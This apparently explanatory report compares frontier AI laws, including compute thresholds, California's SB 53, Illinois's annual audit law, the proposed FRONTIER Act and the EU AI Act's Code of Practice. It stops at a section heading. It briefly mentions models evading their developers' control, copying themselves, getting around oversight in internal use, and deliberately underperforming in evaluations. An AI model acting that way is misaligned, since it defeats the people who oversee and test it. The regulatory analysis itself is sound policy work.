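# Regulating frontier AI: mandatory audits, safety certification and the limits of broad principles

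## Frontier models and the ways to regulate them

Frontier AI regulation is the law that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing software to planning laboratory work, so not even its developer has a full list of what people could do with it. Lawmakers have concentrated on a few of the worst possibilities, mainly help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and models that escape their operators' control.

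Binding law on frontier AI is recent. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. California followed with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls SB 53 the first legislation of its kind in the country. New York and Illinois then adopted laws on the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In Congress, a bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add federal oversight. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as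 pending in committee in September 2026.

### Which models and which companies

Researchers tend to define the frontier by what models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

Legislators have mostly chosen a different measure, training compute, which is the number of elementary arithmetic operations that computers perform while training the model. They chose it mainly because developers know roughly how much compute they are about to buy. Capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Principles to Rules* that a duty that applies before training cannot sensibly depend on them. Under the California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025),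 the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year. It must take into account that companies should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, and that the test should be simple and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

The American threshold is 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second nonstop, would take about 116 days to reach it. The European threshold is 10^25, which the same chips would reach in under 12 days. California counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

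The two figures also have different legal effects. The American laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model above their figure. The EU's category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and a model belongs to it if it has high-impact capabilities. Passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, and it can change the figure as technology moves. Schuett and colleagues concede that compute is a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU figure.

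American laws add a test of company size. California and Illinois define a "large frontier developer" as one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. In California, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but only the large ones must write and follow a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but noted in the same findings that they might pose catastrophic risks later.

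The U.S. House bill classifies developers by AI development spending as well as revenue, both measured over the preceding 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company that spends billions on training before it has many paying customers could therefore fall under the federal category but not California's.

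### Which harms

The American laws use the term catastrophic risk. In California it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident also has to involve the model in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
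- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type, so it doesn't cover a model that repeats a virology textbook. It covers only the help that the model adds, which is much harder to establish than whether the model discussed a dangerous subject. The federal bill is worded slightly differently, covering assistance "that is not publicly available", and it adds cyber weapons to the list.

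The EU's term, systemic risk, is wider. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the explanatory preamble to the AI Act, lists lowered barriers to biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. It also lists disinformation, harmful bias, damage to democratic processes and the disruption of critical sectors, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

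### Why voluntary promises and publication came to seem too little

Before any of these laws applied, companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework. Schuett and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on such efforts. Market pressure pushes developers to spend less on safety than the public would want. The costs of an accident fall largely on outsiders and could exceed what the developer can pay in compensation. They also argue that democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society. Brundage and colleagues add that optional checks put careful companies at a competitive disadvantage, because they bear costs that careless ones avoid.

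These arguments rest more on incentives than on a record of broken promises. California's legislature, by contrast, acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The state responded mainly by making disclosure compulsory, but some of what developers disclose could help attackers. If a developer has tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the most informative details it could publish are the testers' questions, the answers that worried them and how the safeguards it then added work, which are also what an attacker would most want to read. California therefore lets developers redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe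 the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

The remaining information may be hard for an outsider to use. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result, and that interpreting many of the details takes expert judgement. They conclude that independent reviewers need access to non-public material, and they propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence a review deserves. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI models or promote auditing, so they have some stake in that conclusion, but the point about biological testing does not depend on their paper.

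### One duty in six forms

All the laws introduced so far are concerned with keeping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and a legislature could write that duty in quite different ways. No statute contains the wordings below, and the numbers in the last row are arbitrary.

| Form | How a law might word the duty | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The developer shall take reasonable measures to keep its model from giving serious help towards a biological weapon. | A regulator or court judges the measures unreasonable. |
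| Compliance audit | Each year an independent auditor shall report whether the developer carried out the biological tests and safeguards in its safety framework. | The developer hires no auditor, or the auditor finds that it skipped a promised step. |
| Adequacy assessment | An independent assessor shall judge whether the developer's safeguards make the biological risk acceptable. | The assessor judges the safeguards too weak, whatever the framework promised. |
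| Certification | Before sale, the developer or an authorised body shall formally state that the model meets the listed requirements on biological misuse. | The developer sells the model without a certificate, or the certificate is false. |
| Approval before release | The developer shall not release the model until a public authority agrees that the biological risk is acceptable. | The developer releases the model without that agreement. |
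| Prescriptive rule | Before release, the developer shall put 1,000 specified requests about listed pathogens to the model, and shall not release it if it complies with more than five. | The developer runs fewer requests, or releases a model that complied with six. |

A principle and a prescriptive rule differ in who decides what the duty means, and when. Schuett and colleagues use an example from driving. If the law tells motorists to drive at a reasonable speed, each driver decides what is reasonable, and an official may disagree afterwards. If the law sets a limit of 70 miles per hour, the legislature has decided beforehand, and a speed camera can check compliance.

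Most real provisions fall between broad principles and detailed rules. For example, Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring developers to evaluate a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. This is more specific than telling developers to be safe, but it leaves open which tests to run and what result should stop a release, so a developer could comply by asking the model ten questions about anthrax. People also disagree about how specific the law should be.

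Audits, assessments, certificates and approvals are ways of checking whether a requirement has been met. A public authority could approve a model because it seemed safe enough, which applies a principle, or because it passed the 1,000-request test, which applies a rule. Since a check can be combined with either kind of requirement, knowing that a country has an "audit law" is not enough to tell how much the law requires.

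Compliance audits and adequacy assessments are easy to confuse, partly because people call both audits. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that two outside biologists will question each new model for a week. A compliance auditor looks for the contracts, the dates and the biologists' notes. If the biologists did the full week, the developer passes, even if a week was too short to learn anything. An adequacy assessor has to decide whether a week was long enough.

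The FRONTIER Act separates compliance audits from assessments of risk. Large developers would hire a third party each year to audit compliance with their own frameworks. Very large developers would also face an assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. That benchmark is itself a principle, and in biology it could mean weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic.

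Certification and approval both usually come before a product reaches the market, but they differ in who decides. A private body can issue a certificate, as can the manufacturer in some schemes. The EU requires a procedure of this kind, called conformity assessment, for certain "high-risk" AI systems, and the law firm Cooley describes it as related to the Illinois audit. Approval requires a public authority to agree before the product can go on the market.

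### Four questions to ask of any regime

Regulatory regimes of the same form can differ a great deal in practice, mostly in who writes the requirements, who checks compliance, what the checker is allowed to see, and what happens when a requirement isn't met.

Developers often write the requirements they have to meet. California lists the topics a safety framework must cover but lets the developer define the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. One company might set its biological threshold at helping a novice, and another at helping a trained scientist. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official issue minimum requirements for these frameworks, though developers would still write the frameworks themselves. Elsewhere, a legislature, an agency or a standards body may write the requirements.

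The developer's own staff, a paid outside firm or a government inspector could do the checking. Money is a recurring difficulty because the company under review often pays the reviewer. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, allows payment but bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the result.

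Auditors' access varies just as widely. An auditor who can only query the public version of a model sees only the answers its safeguards allow, and learns little about what the model could do if an attacker removed those safeguards. The Illinois text entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

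Schuett and colleagues distinguish measures that act before a failure, such as a licence that the authority can refuse, from measures that punish it afterwards, such as fines, liability for damage or removal from the market. They expect regulators to need several of these together. Illinois has chosen civil penalties, which Latham & Watkins put at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). Which failure triggers the penalty matters a good deal when the risk is a biological weapon. A regulator can fine a developer for a skipped test before the model causes any harm, but if the law penalises only the harm, the fine comes after the attack.

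## The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act is the main example of regulating frontier AI by principle. Its safety duties for the most capable models fit into a single paragraph, which mostly states goals. A voluntary Code of Practice explains in 40 pages how a developer might reach them. The Code gives detailed guidance on how to study a risk and when to report it, but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

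### How a model comes under the duties

The Act puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That benchmark rises whenever someone releases a better model, but the threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a model is presumed to have such capabilities, doesn't rise with it. A model that only just passes the threshold in 2026 may be well behind the frontier. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer can contest the presumption by using evidence of the model's capabilities to show that it doesn't present systemic risk.

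Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it learns that the model will, which can happen before training ends. The Commission can designate a model without being notified, but it first has to find out that the model exists. It ordinarily relies on the developer's own count.

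The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### Four duties in one paragraph

Article 55, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires the developer of such a model to do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
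- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

A developer that ran no tests would clearly be in breach. Most other cases would depend on what "state of the art", "adequate" or "undue" means. The duty to mitigate is the least precise, because it has no stated target. A developer that halves the chance of its model helping someone make a biological weapon has mitigated that risk in the ordinary sense of the word, but it could not tell from Article 55 whether it had done enough.

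Under the article, a developer that follows a harmonised standard would be legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Until the EU publishes one, developers may rely on an approved code of practice to show compliance. A developer that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

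The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out ten commitments that cover a model from development to retirement.

A signatory first writes a safety framework. It describes when the company will run quick tests during development, which risk tiers it uses, what safeguards it would need at each tier and who is responsible for what. It also gives the company's estimate of when it will build a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its existing models. At least once a year after a model's release, the company reviews whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is good enough. This review amounts to both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment, but the company may do it itself.

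The next step is to identify the risks. Every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. The American definitions of catastrophic risk do not include harmful manipulation. The developer must also consider a wider range of harms, including threats to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, and decide which of them count as systemic for its model. It then writes scenarios of how each risk could arise, in an "appropriate" number and level of detail.

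Analysing a risk means gathering background information, testing the model, working out how harm might follow, and estimating its probability and severity. The Code requires testers to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it extra tools. They must also try to rule out deliberate underperformance by the model, and they need adequate access, which may include the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Even after this testing, the risk estimate may be a single word such as "moderate", which each company can interpret differently.

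### Where the developer draws the line

The developer defines tiers for each of the four compulsory risks and chooses where to set them. Samwald and colleagues require the tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached.

Suppose one company sets a biological risk tier at the point where novices using its model complete twice as many steps of a laboratory procedure as novices using a search engine, and a competitor sets its tier at five times as many. If novices complete three times as many steps with either model, only the first company's model has reached its tier, although both tiers are measurable. Each company must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, but the Code contains no probability of disaster or number of expected deaths against which the AI Office could check the justification.

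A developer can still release a model that crosses a tier if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, given the safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier and after adding a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, for abilities that the tests missed and for attackers who get around the safeguards. Its size must again be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. The leading companies therefore help to set the standard by which the AI Office judges them. That standard rises as their methods improve, but it stays low in any area where they all test badly.

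Once a developer has judged a model's risks, the Code lets it go on developing, selling or using the model only if it found them acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A company that released a model after its own process had found the biological risk unacceptable would clearly break the Code. If its staff had instead set the risk tier too high, the AI Office would have to show that the tier was inappropriate.

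### Reports and deadlines

Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the developer explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. The report includes all test results relevant to the risks, how the developer scored them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. It receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary.

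The Code is most exact about timing. The limits below come from the Code, except for the one in the first row, which comes from the Act.

| Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Its model meets the systemic-risk condition, or it learns that the model will | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| It has notified the Commission | Finalise the safety framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release |
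| It finalises or updates the framework | Give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days |
| It releases the model | Provide the Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay |
| The model remains among its most capable | Update the Model Report at least every six months, with some exceptions |
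| The model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Send a first incident report within two days |
| The model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | Send a first report within five days |
| The model contributes to a person's death | Send a first report within ten days |
| The model contributes to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to a breach of fundamental-rights law | Send a first report within 15 days |

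The periods for reporting an incident start when the developer learns that its model was involved. They also apply if the developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, a causal link between the model and the incident. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances.

These provisions are close to prescriptive rules, since compliance can be checked by comparing dates. But their legal force is limited because the Code is voluntary. A signatory that reports a cyber breach on the sixth day has broken the Code, but the Commission would still have to establish that it broke Article 55's duty to report "without undue delay". Missing the deadline would presumably be strong evidence of undue delay.

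The reporting schedule also falls far short of requiring approval before release. A developer may submit its Model Report on the day the model goes on sale, and the AI Office has no right to a waiting period to read it.

The Code is also fairly specific about security and governance. Its security appendix calls for measures such as 256-bit encryption of model weights in transit, though developers may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. One kind of attacker that developers must plan for is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A company can be presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, it puts risk monitoring under an executive who doesn't also run research or product development.

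### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

The Code requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as testing the model themselves. The evaluators may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through management. They must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security. The developer must give them adequate access and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

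External evaluators have a narrower job than the independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act. They test the model, but the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must explain in the Model Report whether and how the evaluators' input influenced its decision to proceed. An evaluator who found that a model gave alarming help with a pathogen could tell the developer, and the AI Office might read about it in the report, but the evaluator couldn't stop the release.

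A developer can skip external evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Imagine a company that has already put its flagship through the full process and now wants to release a smaller, cheaper version. The small model qualifies if:

- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question;
- it scores no higher than the flagship on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk;
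- the company knows of no other difference that could reasonably be expected to make it materially more dangerous.

The exemption sensibly lets skilled evaluators spend their time on new capabilities, and a frontier model that clearly outperforms its predecessors shouldn't qualify. But the developer compares the models itself, with quick benchmarks, and gives its reasons to the AI Office in the Model Report. The reference model can also be one that reached the market before the Code was published and never went through the Code's process, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Code also doesn't expressly require outsiders to have tested the reference model. A company could therefore compare each model with the one before and disregard a small gain each time, and outsiders might never evaluate any model in a long series. The required safety margin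 for uncertainty makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

Developers of similarly safe models also don't have to give outside researchers access after release to look for that risk, and they don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The other exemption applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early. The Code's example of a sufficient effort is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report how it met the conditions for the exemption.

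Without some exception of this kind, a shortage of specialists could hold up every release. But the developer writes the call for evaluators, sets the timetable and judges the applicants. If nobody suitable comes forward, the developer also decides how much extra caution to take, and can still put the model on sale. If the Code had required developers to wait for an evaluator before release, they would have had a strong reason to help train and pay for more evaluators.

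### Signing and refusing to sign

The Commission's list of signatories to the Code in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code.

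Article 55 reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, although commentators sometimes describe signing the Code as creating one too. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to argue that it complies, and it may also reduce a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

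A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. It avoids specific commitments, such as reporting a cyber breach within five days, but has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It could argue that internal testing is enough because Article 55 never mentions outside evaluators, though the Commission might well disagree. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses companies that haven't signed.

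### What the Commission can do

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may know whether a developer's claims about itself are true. A separate law has postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect these powers.

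The Commission usually starts with Article 91. This lets it demand the documents a developer has drawn up under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to Mishcon's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

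The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how such an evaluation works. The Commission must specify in its decision what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. The access must suit the evaluation's purpose, but it can extend to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. Inspectors may examine and modify the system's internal state while they interact with it. They can have every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the Commission can order the developer to switch off logging so that it can't see what the inspectors ask.

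The Commission can select experts through an open call, a standing list built from such a call, or a procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission must weigh a recent contract, but the contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. An outright ban might leave few people to choose from in a small field. Developers can object to an expert but cannot veto one.

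Article 93 of the AI Act covers what the European Commission can ask a developer to change. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, but that provision does not mention Article 55. To request better safeguards against a biological risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", and the article does not expressly require an evaluation first. The wording is a little odd because, read literally, it sets the fewest stated conditions on the most severe measure. A developer can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding.

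Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. These include breaches of the Act's relevant provisions. The Commission can also fine developers on procedural grounds, which are withholding information, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. The procedural grounds matter in a regime of principles because a refusal to open a model to inspectors is easy to establish, whereas proving that a developer did too little to mitigate a risk could take years of argument between experts.

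Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it formally opens proceedings. It must see a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the evidence must at first sight point to an infringement. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release, but the Commission has to initiate it, and the Code may not yet have required the developer to send it the Model Report.

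### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He takes the requests to mean that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready, and to have either signed the Code or complied in another way.

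The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers but did not name the recipients. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) puts their number in the dozens. A Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), puts it at more than 30 and describes separate tracks for the safety of advanced models and for copyright and transparency.

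Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. An open letter to EU leaders, which the same newsletter summarised in November, urged the Commission to follow up its information requests by using the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

### How much rests on the developer's word

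The letter came from three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on developers' self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as those about compute and test results.

The criticism is largely accurate before a model's release. The developer counts its own compute, sets its own risk tiers, decides whether an exemption applies and concludes that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office may not see most of the reasoning until the model goes on sale. After release, the criticism is weaker than it was a year ago, because the AI Office can now demand the underlying documents and rerun tests with the same access as an employee. A developer that lies about its results also risks a fine,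 even if it has broken no other rule. But the AI Office may not have enough staff to do much of this, and Pour Demain has separately found its projected staffing inadequate.

More staff would help check facts but would do less to settle whether a risk is acceptable. GovAI concludes that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so results are hard to compare across companies, and an inspector who confirmed every number in two Model Reports might still not know which model was safer.

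Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70 if refusals count as successes and 40 if they count as failures. If the company has set a tier at 50, the scoring rule determines whether the model crosses it.

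OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. The Code already deals with part of the problem by requiring signatories to report how they scored their tests and to give evaluators the resources to spot refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Martino Lena complains more broadly that dozens of such choices look like technical details, and that developers don't have to identify them as value judgements. She proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public list, drawn up by the regulator, of the points at which developers make these judgements. Each company would have to state and explain its choice at every point. This would make companies easier to compare, but a developer could still choose a high tier as long as it explained why.

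One advantage of the present arrangement is that a code can be revised faster than a statute. A number written into the Act in 2024 might have been badly out of date by 2026, and the Code has already defined "without undue delay" as a number of days with no change to Article 55. The AI Office may not need a revision every time, because signatories accept that they must interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offered a legal interpretation of one commitment and a detailed checklist for carrying it out. However, the checklist covers who in a company is responsible for risk, which is much easier to specify than how much risk the company may take.

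The difference in speed can also be exaggerated. The Commission proposed its amendments to the Act in November 2025, and the Act's consolidated text included them by late July 2026. The amendments attracted attention mainly for postponing rules, and legislators may find it harder to agree on tightening them. Making the code stricter is also difficult, because developers choose whether to sign it. If a revision set a maximum acceptable level of biological risk, a company that disliked the figure could withdraw and propose its own method under Article 55. The Commission would then have to decide whether that method was adequate, and the Act contains no figure for comparison.

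## The Illinois law requiring annual audits

Like the EU's Code of Practice, Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, starts from a safety framework that the developer writes for itself. It is the first American law to require an outsider to check every year whether the developer has followed its framework. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

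### What a large developer must publish

From January 1, 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted lists ten topics for it to cover. Among other things, the developer must describe how it approaches:

- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards, and reviewing whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
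- using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- managing the risks of its own internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The Act sets no thresholds and names no safeguards. Even the item on outside parties doesn't require a developer to hire any. Latham & Watkins call the matching provisions in California and New York a self-described policy commitment. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

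Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add machine-readable summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfil its framework. The Act gives no separate start date for these reports, so they appear to be due from January 1, 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework on which they are based. The gap probably won't matter much, because California has required large developers to have a framework since January 2026.

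Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also file a yearly statement, starting in 2027, that identifies its owners and contacts, and it must pay a share of the cost of administering the Act.

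### The audit clause

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029. The audit also reviews past work, so a developer that releases four models in a year could have all of them on the market before an auditor examines its work on any of them.

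The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and redactions, as well as a ban on false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so a developer that failed to report a serious incident to the state could pass its audit, unless its own framework had promised to report it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations, which is broader than the wording supports.

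An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It doesn't need a licence or the state's approval. Read literally, the clause doesn't require those experts to work on the audit, although the report must list everyone who did.

The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a "financial interest" in each other but doesn't define the term. It clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, and less clearly covers one that earns most of its income from other work for the developer. The clause doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and never has to change auditors. The fee can't depend on the findings, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next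 year.

The Act gives the auditor a right to see necessary "materials", including unredacted documents, but doesn't expressly extend that right to the models or the staff. Logs may be enough to confirm that a test took place, but an auditor checking a claim that a safeguard blocks certain requests would want to try some, and the Act doesn't make clear whether the developer must allow this.

The developer's power to restrict note-taking and copying may cause more trouble. Auditors ordinarily keep working papers that record the evidence for each conclusion, partly so that others can check the work later. If an auditor could take no notes, readers would have to trust its memory. The legislature seems to have expected auditors to keep such papers, since the law exempts them from freedom-of-information requests if they reach the state.

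The finished report has to contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it has appointed and empowered the senior staff responsible;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the firm manages conflicts;
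- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls could be the most useful part, because it requires more than a yes-or-no answer. Latham & Watkins suggests that the controls might include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk and documented procedures for escalating incidents. An auditor could report, for example, that a company had a safety officer but that product managers regularly overruled her.

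### Who sees only a redacted copy

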